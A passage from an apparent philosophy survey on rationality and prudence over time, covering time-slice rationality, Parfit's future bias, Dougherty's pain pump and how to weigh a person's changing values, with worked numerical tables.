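A critic can accept that Alice never had the whole series as an option and still think the series reflects badly on her. We judge people by patterns as well as by single acts, as when we call someone unreliable. The comparison with prisoners is also imperfect, since Alice presumably cares about herself on Thursday, while the prisoners may care nothing for each other. Hedden answers in a note that if we ought to care about our future selves, our present preferences should reflect that concern, and we don't need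 an extra rule against losing out over time.

### One glass at the party

Bratman uses a case of temptation to test these views. In the morning Ana resolves to drink only one glass of wine at a party. She thinks more wine would give her 3 units of enjoyment and 5 units of discomfort from tomorrow's hangover. She also knows that at the party she will judge the extra wine to be worth 7 units, and that by the next day she will again think it was worth 3 and regret drinking it. At the party, her judgement shifts as she expected.

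On Hedden's view, Ana's resolution has no authority of its own. If drinking more now seems best to her, and her judgement is reasonable, she ought to drink more. She could have avoided the problem earlier by staying at home, since Hedden allows that someone may decline an invitation because she expects to procrastinate if she accepts. But time-slice rationality can also support keeping the resolution. Hedden thinks we should defer to people whose judgement we take to be better than ours, and that our earlier and later selves qualify on the same terms as anyone else. If Ana at the party trusts her sober judgement more than her present one, she should follow it, as she might follow a sober friend's. Bratman notes, however, that she will probably think her earlier and later judgements are the mistaken ones.

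In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton advises against reopening the question. He thinks of a resolution as an intention formed to withstand inclinations one expects to have, so it would be pointless if one reconsidered it whenever they appeared. On this view, it is rational for Ana to have a habit of not reconsidering, and therefore rational to stick to one glass. Holton's advice does not help if Ana has already reconsidered, as people at parties often do. *Guard against temptation* describes two puzzles for accounts like his: how someone can be motivated to follow a plan that goes against her current judgement, and how it can be rational to form the plan if she can predict that her judgement will shift. Its solution distinguishes the judgement of the time-slice from that of the person over time, and lets the time-slice identify with the person.

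Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, distinguishes governing oneself at a time from governing oneself over time. A person governs herself at a given time if she acts from a coherent standpoint, made up of her plans, policies and values. To govern herself over time, she must do this at each point, and her plans must also link what she does at different times, as when she fills in tonight the details of what she decided this morning. Bratman compares a planner's relation to her earlier self with that of people who build a cathedral over several generations and coordinate with predecessors they cannot consult. Ulysses successfully manages his own conduct by having himself tied to the mast, but he isn't governing himself while the sirens sing.

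At the party Ana seems bound to fail. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against her present judgement, and if she drinks more, she breaks with her plan. Bratman's solution is that she may also have the end of governing her own life over time. Without this end, drinking more looks better by 2 units. If the end adds 3 units in favour of keeping her resolution, stopping at one glass is better by 1, and she can keep to her plan without acting against her present judgement. If it adds only 1 unit, she still thinks drinking more is better, and Bratman accepts that willpower would not then be a form of self-governance. The same end could give Sartre's young man a reason to stay with his mother once he has chosen to, although his values alone permit either choice.

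Bratman chooses this end carefully. A bare desire to be consistent would be a taste for mental tidiness, and a wish not to waste earlier efforts would not help Ana, who has made none. According to Shemmer, in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, Bratman wants self-governance to provide a reason on each particular occasion, not merely a general policy that one could break when it suited. But the end matters for Ana as part of her standpoint at the party, together with her memory of the morning. Hedden could therefore accept everything Bratman says about her, since it all concerns her present state. They would disagree about someone who lacks the end. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) thinks there is rational pressure on planning agents to have it, but even this might be a demand on what they care about at each moment.

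Korsgaard makes a stronger claim, that someone who never carries her intentions forward is not fully an agent. In a 1989 article replying to Parfit, she argued that a person is unified by the need to act and by having only one body to act with. Almost any action takes time, so someone choosing an action identifies with the person who will finish it. If Ana resolved only to stop at one glass unless she felt like another, she hardly made a resolution at all, so Korsgaard's view favours stopping at one. The view is persuasive about someone like Jeremy, but Ana has kept most of her plans all year, and one extra evening of wine will not stop her from being an agent. It is hard to see how the argument could show that this lapse is irrational.

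### What follows for prudence

Time-slice rationality does not imply the present-aim theory. Suppose a person is required at every moment to care equally about all the remaining parts of her life. This is a requirement at a time, because meeting it doesn't depend on what she cared about yesterday, and Ana violates it by refusing the treatment today. Hedden's note about Alice is compatible with such a rule. A defender of Sidgwick can even accept that nobody is ever irrational for changing her mind, provided that rationality determines what she should care about at each moment.

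Hedden's argument from identity is more of a threat to the self-interest theory, if we extend it from belief to concern. Suppose Pre can accept 2 units of pain now to spare Lefty 10 units after the teletransportation. On the self-interest theory, whether she should do so depends on whether Lefty will be Pre. If rational requirements should never depend on such questions, we should reject the theory, but we could still accept neutralism, on which Lefty's pain gives Pre a reason whoever Lefty is. The present-aim theory also avoids the problem, because on that theory what Pre should do depends only on what she now cares about.

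Requirements across time do not establish that rationality requires prudence either, though they do apply to one familiar kind of imprudence. Suppose Ana wants the treatment but books and cancels it every month because the day never seems right. Bratman and Holton can both explain what is going wrong. They have no similar objection to Ana if she decided years ago never to bother with it and has not wavered since.

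They may even have to support her. Suppose this steadfast Ana walks past the clinic one afternoon and briefly judges that she ought to go in. She foresaw this judgement, resolved to ignore it, and knows that by evening she will be glad she kept walking. Her case has the same structure as the party case, except that prudence is the temptation. Bratman could reply that the aim of self-governance is only one consideration and that her fear of the later pain might outweigh it. But then her concern about the pain is what favours going in, and her plan still counts against it.

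## Preferring past pain to future pain

Many people who are biased towards the near future wish they weren't. Most of us also prefer our pains to be in the past and our pleasures in the future, but few see anything wrong with that. Parfit argued that this preference, called future bias, is a problem for prudence, because anyone who condemns near bias on the ground that timing never matters must also condemn future bias.

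In his main example, Parfit is in hospital for a kind of surgery that is completely safe and always works, but he has to cooperate with the surgeon and so cannot have an anaesthetic. Because the operation is so painful, the staff afterwards give patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. He wakes up and cannot remember going to sleep. His nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she does not know which. While she goes to find out, he hopes that he had the operation yesterday, although this would mean nine more hours of pain in his life.

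The amnesia makes the comparison between past and future pain fair. Someone who expects pain this afternoon can imagine how bad it will be, but has nothing like a memory of it. If Parfit could remember yesterday's operation, he would have a memory of the past pain with no equivalent for the future pain, and such memories are sometimes painful themselves. Some writers think one may ignore a future pain that memory will not link to the rest of one's life. Parfit answers that the patient keeps all his memories during the operation. He adds that someone who knows he is about to die would still be concerned to learn that his death will be painful, though he will never remember the pain.

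For readers who distrust the drug, he gives a second case without it. He wakes up remembering a long period of pain yesterday, but not how long it was. Either he suffered for five hours and it is over, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. He again hopes for the first, though it contains five hours of pain rather than three. Brink's *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* raises the worry that dreading a pain is itself painful, so a future pain brings extra suffering unless one can also recollect the past one. The second case helps with this worry because he remembers yesterday's pain. A few hours of dread would also hardly make up for the nine hours' difference in the first case.

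Parfit's two cases require different strengths of bias. Suppose a person gives an hour of past pain *w* times the weight of an hour of future pain. She shares Parfit's preference in the first case if 10*w* < 1, so *w* must be below 0.1, and in the second if 5*w* < 2*w* + 1, so *w* need only be below a third. Parfit relied on his own reactions and a guess about other people's. *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (2020) points out that philosophers had taken it as self-evident that people have such preferences. According to *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, the experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Greene and colleagues both suggest that future bias is not absolute. This counts against Meghan Sullivan's claim that people give past pains and pleasures no weight, but the two sets of results disagree about how strong the bias is. We therefore can't safely assume that most people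 would prefer ten past hours of pain to one future hour. Parfit's challenge to prudence doesn't depend on that, though, since any *w* below 1 departs from temporal neutrality.

Future bias does not by itself excuse Ana's refusal of the treatment, because both of her pains are in the future. But if she may rationally care less about a pain because it happened yesterday, the self-interest theorist can no longer tell Proximus that timing has no rational significance. The theorist needs a more specific reason why it is irrational for her to care less about a pain because it is twenty years away.

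### Can one bias be rational without the other?

Parfit objects to the argument that it is sensible to care less about the past because we cannot affect it. He argues that we remain biased towards the future even when we can't affect that either. A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured later today, and that nothing can prevent it, will still be greatly relieved when the torture is over.

A self-interest theorist could answer that attitudes are not precise enough to fit every case. We can often do something about future pains, and a person who minded past pains just as much would be distracted from the ones she could still prevent. But near bias can be excused in a similar way. There is less time to prevent a pain due this afternoon than one due next year, so it is useful to attend to the nearer one first. *No tears for spilt milk*, a doctoral thesis from St Andrews, nevertheless condemns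 near bias and defends future bias, partly on the ground that we control only the future. Any such defence has to explain why the prisoner's attitude is reasonable.

The two biases also seem to differ in the harm they do. Proximus can exchange an hour of pain today for ten hours next year, but nobody can exchange it for ten hours yesterday. So near bias often makes people act against their interests, and future bias apparently never does. Parfit thinks harm is the wrong test of whether a bias is irrational. If the person you love most is killed, your grief may be bad for you, and perhaps you should eventually try to reduce it, but that does not make it irrational. The test also assumes that what matters is what is bad for someone over a whole life, which a defender of near bias denies.

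Parfit also thinks that future bias is bad for us. He imagines a man called Timeless, who is as distressed by a reminder that he once had a month of agony as he would be by news of a month to come, and as pleased by past enjoyments as by future ones. Parfit himself was not at all distressed by thinking about the worst pain he could remember, which lasted for three days in 1979. Timeless does not get the relief of having a bad thing behind him, but he is not sad when good things are over. He can safely forget most of his bad experiences and dwell on the good ones, but he could not safely be so selective about the future. On the last day of his life he can look back on all of it, much as someone who had just begun to exist could look forward to all of it. Parfit allows that this would not console people whose pleasure in the future comes from making plans. His claim that we would be happier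 without the bias is speculative, but his point about grief is enough to answer the argument from harm.

### Does the passage of time make the difference?

Parfit also imagines Timeless in the hospital. His operation lasts ten hours whichever patient he is, and the nurse returns with the good news that it was yesterday. Timeless is as glum as before, because the ordeal is still as long and as much a part of his life. Most people think he is making a mistake, but it is hard to say what the mistake is. Telling him that the pain is over and done with only repeats that it is in the past.

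We might say that a future pain is getting closer and a past one is moving away. Podgorski divides theories of time into static ones, on which events are only earlier or later than each other, and dynamic ones, on which time really passes. On a static theory, caring more about the future looks like caring more about whatever is on one's left. A dynamic theory allows a deep difference between past and future, but Podgorski finds that the main dynamic theories do little to explain why this difference should matter.

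| Theory | What exists | Does it support future bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Only the present | No, because past and future pains are equally unreal |
| Moving spotlight | Past, present and future, with something special about the present | No, because past and future have the same status |
| Growing block | The past and the present | No, and it might support the opposite bias |
| Shrinking block | The present and the future | Perhaps, but almost nobody believes the theory |

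Bradford Saad has argued that we should give the growing block theory at least a little credence, and that this creates a presumption in favour of caring more about the past. Podgorski thinks several dynamic theories fit a bias towards the present better than a bias towards the future, since on them only present experiences are both real and felt.

He also describes a patient who can have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel by time machine to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. The second option would put her pain in the distant past, but nobody would recommend it, because she would still have to go through it. People therefore seem to care about their own future experience, not the world's future. Psychological connectedness doesn't explain this, since a person is about as closely connected to herself yesterday as to herself tomorrow. Karhu (2022) instead proposes that the difference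 lies in dependence, since a person's later experiences depend on her present ones, while her earlier experiences do not. Podgorski accepts this difference but cannot see why it should matter. A teacher shapes her students' beliefs as her own teachers shaped hers, but this seems no reason for her to care more about her students' interests than about her teachers'.

Someone might reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that it is a basic truth that past suffering does not matter. Parfit takes this reply seriously but offers a case against it. He imagines being in exile and hearing that his widowed mother, who he knows is dying, faces several months of terrible pain that no drug can relieve. A day later he learns that she has already been through those months of pain and died. If past suffering does not matter, he ought to be hugely relieved, as if she had died painlessly. But he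 is sure that he would be almost as distressed as before.

One could say that he feels sympathy for his mother, which is still appropriate when suffering is past, but that concern about it would be irrational. Parfit answers that the news would then have to change his feelings a great deal, removing the concern and leaving only the sympathy. It would not, because he could do nothing for her even on the first day, and his concern was already only sadness. He also isn't upset merely because she died in pain. He thinks he would be almost as upset if she had enjoyed a month without pain before she died.

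He also doesn't think it plausible that past pain matters a little but less than future pain, since a past pain is completely past. This objection is weaker than the others because, although an event is either past or not, that does not settle how much weight it deserves. The experiments suggest that people do give some weight to past pain.

Parfit concludes that the self-interest theorist has two views left. He can require neutrality about all times, which makes it irrational to be relieved when an ordeal is over, or he can appeal to the passage of time, which makes it irrational to grieve over what one's mother went through. To make the first view easier to accept, Parfit suggests that evolution may have given us future bias about our own lives, and that we see more clearly when we think about other people's. If so, the mother case supports neutrality. But an attitude can have an evolutionary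 origin without being mistaken, so a neutralist who relies on this explanation needs another objection to the bias.

### Brief and narrow preferences

Brink objects that future bias is temporary. Before entering the hospital, Parfit would prefer the one-hour operation, and after leaving he would prefer to have had it. He hopes for the ten-hour operation only in between, when it would be behind him and the shorter one would be ahead. Brink compares this with a case from Plato's *Protagoras* where a person calmly decides against an indulgence, overrates it when it is close, and regrets it afterwards. When a brief judgement disagrees with calmer ones before and after it, we have some reason to distrust it.

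This comparison works only if closeness to the pain distorts the patient's judgement, but he knows exactly how long each operation is. Someone who thinks it matters whether a pain is still to come will expect his preference to change when one of the pains is over, just as someone who wants to catch a train stops wanting it to be late once he is on board.

Brink also observes that the preference applies to only a few kinds of event. If he got drunk at the firm's party last night and cannot remember what he did, he will desperately hope that he was not the guest who insulted the boss. He would gladly commit a small blunder this evening if that meant he had not disgraced himself yesterday. Brink suggests that a bias limited to one's own pains may not threaten temporal neutrality as such. But Parfit had already said that the bias does not apply to pride and shame, and pains are the standard examples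 in arguments for prudence. If the timing of a pain can matter, Sidgwick's principle is false as it stands.

### Dougherty's pain pump

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, showed that future bias can affect what people do through insurance, even though nobody can act to move a pain into the past. His argument concerns people who are both future-biased and risk averse. Faced with an even chance of a good or a bad outcome, they will always give up at least a little on average to narrow the gap between the two. For example, someone with an even chance of winning $20 or nothing might prefer an even chance of $8.90 or $10.90, although this lowers the average winnings from $10 to $9.90.

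Suppose Ana enters hospital on Monday with an even chance of either of two courses of surgery. The early course means four hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. The late course means three hours on Thursday. Each operation causes amnesia for several days, but she has a calendar by her bed.

1. On Monday all the pain is in the future, so the early course is the bad outcome (300 minutes) and the late course the good one (180 minutes). The hospital offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 if she is on the late course. It narrows the gap from 120 minutes to 60 and adds one minute to the pain she can expect on average. She takes it.
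2. On Wednesday she does not know whether she had an operation the day before. If she did, those four hours are past and she no longer minds them, which leaves only 31 minutes to come. If she is on the late course, she has 211 minutes to come. The early course is now the good outcome.
3. The hospital offers her a second pill, which adds 30 minutes on the early course and removes 30 on the late one. It narrows the gap from 180 minutes to 120 and leaves the average unchanged. She takes that too.

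| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain without pills | 300 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Effect of Monday's pill | −29 | +31 |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | +30 | −30 |
| Total pain with both pills | 301 minutes | 181 minutes |

Whichever course Ana is on, she suffers for an extra minute and gains nothing. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because on each day she prefers to take that day's pill whether or not she takes the other. (If she would not accept an extra minute of pain for Monday's pill, some shorter time will do.) Alice's trades have the same structure, and Hedden's reply about Alice can be made here too. Ana never chooses the pair of pills, so perhaps she is not irrational for ending up with both.

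Dougherty is not persuaded by the comparison with ordinary changes of mind. A person who is left-wing at twenty and conservative at fifty no longer endorses her earlier views, whereas Ana still thinks on Wednesday that her Monday preferences were the right ones to have on Monday. He finds it plausible that preferences a person endorses throughout should not work against each other, but he does not claim to have refuted future bias. One could also blame risk aversion, or say that each attitude is permissible alone and only the combination is irrational, though he worries that this would be ad hoc.

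*Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) accepts that the combination is irrational but uses survey data to argue that we should not infer that either attitude is irrational by itself. It adds that if one of them is irrational, the data give no reason to think it is future bias. This seems right as a reply to the argument from pills, which treats the two attitudes alike.

Christian Tarsney describes a case that does not depend on risk aversion. A demon has given Tim so many thousands of electric shocks that he has lost count, and now offers him one more. If Tim accepts, the demon will send a servant back in time with instructions to give him 10,000 shocks in the first place. If he refuses, the number will be 10,005. A strongly future-biased Tim would refuse, because the extra five shocks are in the past. Tarsney thinks this is reasonable.

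Podgorski turns the case into a pump by adding an offer on the first day to cancel three of the early shocks in return for two later ones. All the shocks are in the future on that day, so Tim accepts. By the end he has had 10,004 shocks, when he could have had 10,001 by rejecting the first offer and accepting the last shock. This case doesn't require risk aversion, but it does require a time machine. Tarsney has a version without a time machine, but it relies on a disputed theory of rational choice that allows people to choose an act because it is good evidence about the past.

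Dougherty later argued directly that future bias is irrational. In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), he claims that the rate at which a person trades pain against other kinds of goods must be the same whether the pain is past or future. Suppose Ana thinks that avoiding an hour of pain tomorrow is worth missing a friend's wedding. On his view, she must still think so after the pain is over. A defender of future bias will say that the rate ought to change because the pain no longer lies ahead of her, so the dispute is close to the original one about whether future bias is rational.

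### The argument from regret

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that it is untenable to reject near bias but accept future bias, and that anyone who rejects near bias should be neutral about all times. In one of their arguments, which is about planning, Jack wins a free meal on Monday morning at an excellent French restaurant, which he can have on any night in the next week. Every night would be equally convenient and the meal equally good, so he goes that evening. On Tuesday he wishes the meal were still to come, and so he regrets his choice, in the sense that he would prefer to have chosen differently.

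The same will happen after any night except the last one available. Greene and Sullivan add the principle that a fully informed person may rationally avoid options she knows she will regret, in favour of options she knows she will never regret. If future bias is rational, Jack may therefore put the meal off until the last possible night just to avoid regret. They think he could do so even if the meal would be much worse by then, which is absurd. Since they find the principle plausible, they blame future bias.

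Podgorski replies that the absurd version doesn't follow. If Jack books the worse meal, he will regret it immediately, because both meals are still in the future. In the remaining version, all the meals are equally good, and saving the treat for last is not obviously foolish. *Future Bias and Regret* makes the related point that regrets change over time and come in degrees. A person who wants to avoid regret can rank the regrets she expects, and doesn't have to make absurd plans to avoid them all. Scheffler has also defended future bias against its critics.

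The principle about regret is doubtful in any case. Podgorski borrows a counterexample from Richard Pettigrew, in which a diner chooses between two set menus. The first starts with a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it ends with the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes him hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and it ends with the ice cream. He will regret choosing the first menu, because he will wish he had the ice cream, but he will not regret choosing the second. Yet it is hardly sensible to choose a dessert he will hate over one he will love.

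Podgorski suggests revising the principle so that perhaps a rational person should avoid only the regrets she now endorses. The diner does not now endorse the tastes that the pills will give him, so he can disregard the regrets they cause. Jack, by contrast, seems committed to endorsing the future bias he will have on Tuesday, since he already has it on Monday. This version is more plausible than the original principle, but Podgorski admits that it is hard to say what endorsing a future preference means. It cannot simply mean wanting to have the preference, because Jack might be glad to wake up on Tuesday without his future bias.

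Even a successful argument against future bias would not apply to the version of Ana who cares only about the present moment, since she treats the past and the future alike.

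## Prudence when a person's values change

Ana's pain in 2046 will hurt her no matter how her values change before then. Many other things people plan for will benefit them only if they still value those things when the time comes. Someone who expects her values to change has to decide whether to plan by the values she has now or the ones she will have later.

It is often easy to say what prudence requires when a person's values will change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines that Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so he should keep his money. This is a change of taste, and if Erik wants to go on such rides only for as long as he enjoys them, it doesn't conflict with anything he wants now.

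Ideals are different, because they are not usually conditional on the person continuing to hold them. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives the example of wanting to be honest and healthy in the future, even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. Someone with this ideal who foresees the change thinks that honesty will still matter but that he will no longer see why.

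### Nagel's doubt and the Russian nobleman

Nagel saw that ideals were a problem for his view that reasons are timeless. In a passage that *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* quotes, he imagined someone who expects to accept principles he now finds pernicious, and by then to find his present values pernicious. Prudence requires this person to promote whatever there will be reason for. But Nagel wasn't sure that the person's present beliefs give him any grounds for judging what he will have reason to do later. If they don't, Nagel thought, the requirement of prudence may not apply.

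The charge of dissociation does not seem to apply to someone who expects to acquire pernicious values either. Unlike Ana, who already recognises that her later pain will be bad, he doesn't recognise the later reasons at all. He can accept that the later time is real and that he will be the person alive then, and still think that he will be wrong.

Parfit's example is a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and regard the man who begs her "only as his corrupted later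 self".

Parfit was mainly interested in whether the older man could release her from the promise. Brink uses the case to test prudence. He thinks the problem would disappear if the young man's remark about ceasing to exist were literally true, because the older man would then be someone else and prudence would not require the young man to give up anything for him. But a change of ideals does not end a person's life, so the older man will be the same nobleman, and temporal neutrality seems to require the young man to take his later wishes into account.

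The young man wants to help the peasants, and a neutralist would just ask how much good the land would do them. To keep the example about prudence, suppose that his ideals are also about what makes his own life go well. He now thinks that living off other people's work would degrade him. When he is older, he will think that a man lives well by looking after what his family has built.

### Weighing present and later values

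Suppose he can give all the land away (A), keep all of it (B), or give most of it away and keep a modest farm (C). The table shows how well his life goes under each option, judged by his present values and his later ones.

| Option | Present values | Later values | Average with equal weights | Average with three quarters of the weight on present values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives all the land away | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 7.75 |
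| B: keeps all the land | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| C: keeps a modest farm | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, the compromise wins easily, although neither the young man nor the older one would rank it first. If present values get a share *w* of the weight, A scores 10*w* + (1 − *w*), which exceeds 7 only when *w* is more than two thirds. B wins only if *w* is less than a sixth.

These calculations assume that 7 units by his present values are worth as much as 7 units by his later ones. We usually measure how much a person values something by the risks he would take for it. The young man's score of 7 for C means that he finds it as good as a gamble with a 5/8 chance of A and a 3/8 chance of B. The older man's 7 means that he finds C as good as a gamble with a 6/7 chance of B and a 1/7 chance of A. But the scores for the best and worst options are arbitrary. We could multiply all of the older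 man's scores by 6 and they would describe his attitudes to these gambles just as well. With equal weights, B would then win. If we multiplied them by 0.4 instead, A would win. The gambles let us compare scores within each set of values, but not between the two sets.

Economists face the same difficulty when comparing two people, and Pettigrew reviews their solutions. One is to score everybody's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Under this rule, C still wins with equal weights. But suppose the older man, unlike the younger, also considers being sent to Siberia, which he thinks would be far worse than losing the land and would score at −92 on the table's scale. The rule now compresses his scores for A, B and C into the range from 0.93 to 1, and A wins. It is hard to believe that the young man should give everything away because he will one day have a more vivid fear of Siberia.

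John Harsanyi suggested that we make such comparisons by empathy, asking whether we would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another. This may be easier with one's own later self than with a stranger, but L. A. Paul has argued that some changes, such as becoming a parent, are too great for anyone to imagine the result accurately beforehand. It is also hard to find an outcome that the nobleman values equally before and after the change. Eating chocolate ice cream as a landowner is a different outcome from eating it as a farmer, and his younger and older selves disagree about how good it is to be either. Pettigrew thinks it more promising to compare differences. The nobleman might truthfully say at both ages that having chocolate rather than vanilla improves his day by the same small amount, which would fix a common unit. This assumes that he can tell whether a difference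 matters to him as much as it used to. Someone who denies this will say that "equal weights" has no meaning here.

### Brink's appeal to the worth of ideals

Brink thinks that what prudence requires depends on how good the ideals are. He points out that many conflicts between a person's present and future ideals are avoidable, since what a person comes to value depends partly on what he does now. Whether a radical young socialist becomes complacent, for example, probably depends on the choices he makes. If his present ideals are worthwhile, he may be able to avoid the conflict by living in a way that preserves them.

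Some conflicts are unavoidable, however. If the later ideals are better, Brink thinks the person has objective reason to favour them, even if he can't yet see this. If neither set of ideals is any good, he should look for a third. Nagel can therefore answer that if the young nobleman is right that it is degrading to live off the peasants, he will still have reason not to do so at fifty, whatever he believes by then.

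When both ideals are good, Brink recommends accommodation. His example is someone who wants to excel as a professional athlete now and will later want to succeed in a different career that requires years of training. She should restrain her present ambition enough to keep the later one possible. Option C is an accommodation of this kind. If no such option exists, Brink allows her to settle for modest success in both, or to choose one by a procedure that gives each an equal chance, such as tossing a coin, and pursue it wholeheartedly. Neutrality between ideals therefore differs from choosing the highest average. In the table, A beats B by half a point, but if C were unavailable, Brink would let the nobleman toss a coin between them.

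Brink (2003), in *Prudence and Authenticity*, argues that being true to oneself supports temporal neutrality, though some readers will feel that a person who holds back for the sake of ideals she doesn't share is being untrue to herself. On his view, a person lasts a whole lifetime, so to be true to herself she must be true to all of her reasonable ideals, not only those she has today.

This is persuasive about the athlete, who can probably already see the value of her later career. It is less helpful to the nobleman, who has to judge which ideals are better from his present point of view. At twenty-five he will conclude that prudence favours giving the land away, and at fifty that it favoured keeping it. Brink's distinction between objective and subjective reasons allows one of these conclusions to be mistaken, but at each age he will think the other one is. The theory does at least require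 the young man to consider whether he might become wiser with age, which he avoids doing when he calls his later self corrupted.

### If no ideal is better than another

A subjectivist, who thinks that ideals have worth only because people value them, can't accept Brink's answer. The simplest alternative is the present-aim theory, on which only present values count. It implies that the young man should choose A, and that at fifty he should try to get the land back. A subjectivist who wants to keep some form of prudence has to find a way to take both sets of values into account without ranking them.

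Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group. The present self decides for the group by taking a weighted average of their values. Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on the weights. They don't have to be equal, because requiring that would make some people feel that their decisions were not their own. He suggests that one may reasonably give more weight to selves with whom one has more in common, including shared values. His version of the nobleman is Fernando, who can now sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Because his retired self's values differ from his present ones, Fernando may give them less weight and sign the agreement.

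Suppose the nobleman gives his later values 30 per cent of the weight, so that A narrowly beats C, by 7.3 to 7. If the older man would hate A enough to score it at −20, A's average would drop to 1. With fixed weights, the young man would have to give in to his later self just because that self had become more extreme. Pettigrew avoids this by letting the weight fall as the values move further apart. But the same rule helps a young bigot who expects to become humane. The more humane he will be, the less he needs to care about his later opinion of his present conduct. Most people would want to treat the bigot and the nobleman differently, and a subjectivist can do so only by appealing to his own values.

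Donald Bruckner, in his 2001 dissertation *Contractarian Prudence*, models prudence on theories of justice in which fair principles are those that people with conflicting interests would agree to. The parties to his hypothetical agreement are the temporal parts of one person. The nobleman's younger and older parts would plausibly settle on C, and they might not need a common unit for comparing their scores. John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains. If both parts would score 0 without an agreement, the products are 10 for A, 16 for B and 49 for C, and multiplying all of one part's scores by 6 doesn't change the order of the products.

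The result of bargaining depends on what would happen if the parts failed to agree. In reality the young man would sign the document and get his 10 units, so he has nothing to gain from bargaining. To reach C, we have to take away his advantage of acting first. That seems fair, but he may ask why he should be fair to his later self. Sidgwick allowed that one could put a similar question to an egoist.

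Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses a different kind of case, in which a person's choice determines what he will value. He imagines someone who will wish he were single if he marries, and will wish he were married if he stays single. His solution is to count how a person feels about a life while he is leading it, and to disregard how he would have felt about a life he never led. The 2007 paper gives numbers for cases like this, positive for lives the person favours and negative for lives he dislikes.

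| What he does | His score for marriage | His score for single life |
|---|---|---|
| First case: marries | −2 | 0 |
| First case: stays single | 8 | 6 |
| Second case: marries | 0 | −2 |
| Second case: stays single | 8 | 6 |

In the first case, the person would give marriage −2 if married and single life 6 if single. Bykvist compares these two scores, so the person is better off single. In the second case, the person would prefer marriage whichever life he led, but single life is the only one he would favour while living it. Bykvist concludes that we must give up the attractive idea that a life is better for someone if he would prefer it whichever life he led. A critic may find it hard to accept that such a steady preference counts for nothing. But we can make these comparisons without a common unit, knowing only whether the person would like, dislike or be indifferent to each life while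 living it.

The nobleman's values at one time in his life conflict with his values at another. The 2007 paper sets such conflicts aside by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. The natural way to extend Bykvist's idea would be to judge each period by the values the person has in that period. The nobleman's years as a landowner would then count as good or bad by his later values alone, and B would be the better option. A young man with ideals about his whole life will object that this approach ignores those ideals completely.

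### Does a childhood wish still count?

Most people have lost some of their earlier ambitions. As a small boy, Richard Hare wanted to be an engine driver. He asks whether this should matter if someone offers him the job at eighteen, when he is about to take a doctorate in Greek literature. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do for oneself based partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

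Many childhood wishes are easy to dismiss. A boy who wants to be a train driver probably doesn't know what the job is like, and he may want to do it only if he would still enjoy it when he grows up. But when Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it. He asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now that he no longer wants to.

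This is awkward for anyone who combines temporal neutrality with a desire-based account of a person's good. If my good consists in getting what I want, and it doesn't matter when I want it, then past desires should count as much as future ones. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, accepts something like this when he describes a most prudent person as one who always acted so as to best coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. If we exclude past desires because the person no longer has them, the young nobleman can ask why he should count desires that he doesn't have yet. He can also object to the exclusion because his socialism will be a past desire by the time he is fifty, and his document is an attempt to make it count then.

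The proposals differ about Hare's boy. Brink says that a person must be true to all of her reasonable ideals, and that her past is as much a part of her as her future. Read literally, this gives the boy's ambition some claim on the scholar, if it was an ideal and not just a fancy. Brink could reply that driving trains was only ever worth doing because of what is good about it, so the boy's having wanted to do it adds nothing. On Bruckner's model, the answer depends on whether the boy is a party to the agreement. If he is, he would favour a rule that honours old ambitions, but the scholar would bear the burden of following it and might reasonably refuse. If Bykvist's idea is extended in the way described above, the boy's wish does not count at all, since he did not have it while leading the life it was about.

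Pettigrew defends past desires at greater length. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and saw less of her friends so that she could practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Now she receives a university place and an invitation to join a band on the same day. He compares her with Roshni, who is leaning slightly against going to university but knows that her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal to educate her, wanted her to go. Nobody would think it unreasonable for Roshni to let this tip the balance. Blandine has also benefited from sacrifices, since she would not have got her university place without all that study. He therefore thinks she may give some weight to the values of the earlier selves who made them. He also argues that people are sometimes obliged to do this.

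Unlike Blandine, Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves kept its values for as long as it existed. This reply works only if we treat past selves as something like separate people. Someone who thinks of Blandine as one lasting person will say that she is free to release herself from her own projects. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't apply to the boy who wanted to drive trains, unless he gave something up for the scholar's benefit. It also bases the claim of past desires on gratitude or fairness, and Pettigrew himself says that the few constraints he finds on the weights are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Dorsey (2018), in *Prudence and past selves*, argues that we can benefit our past selves, and that traditional approaches to prudence can't easily accommodate this.

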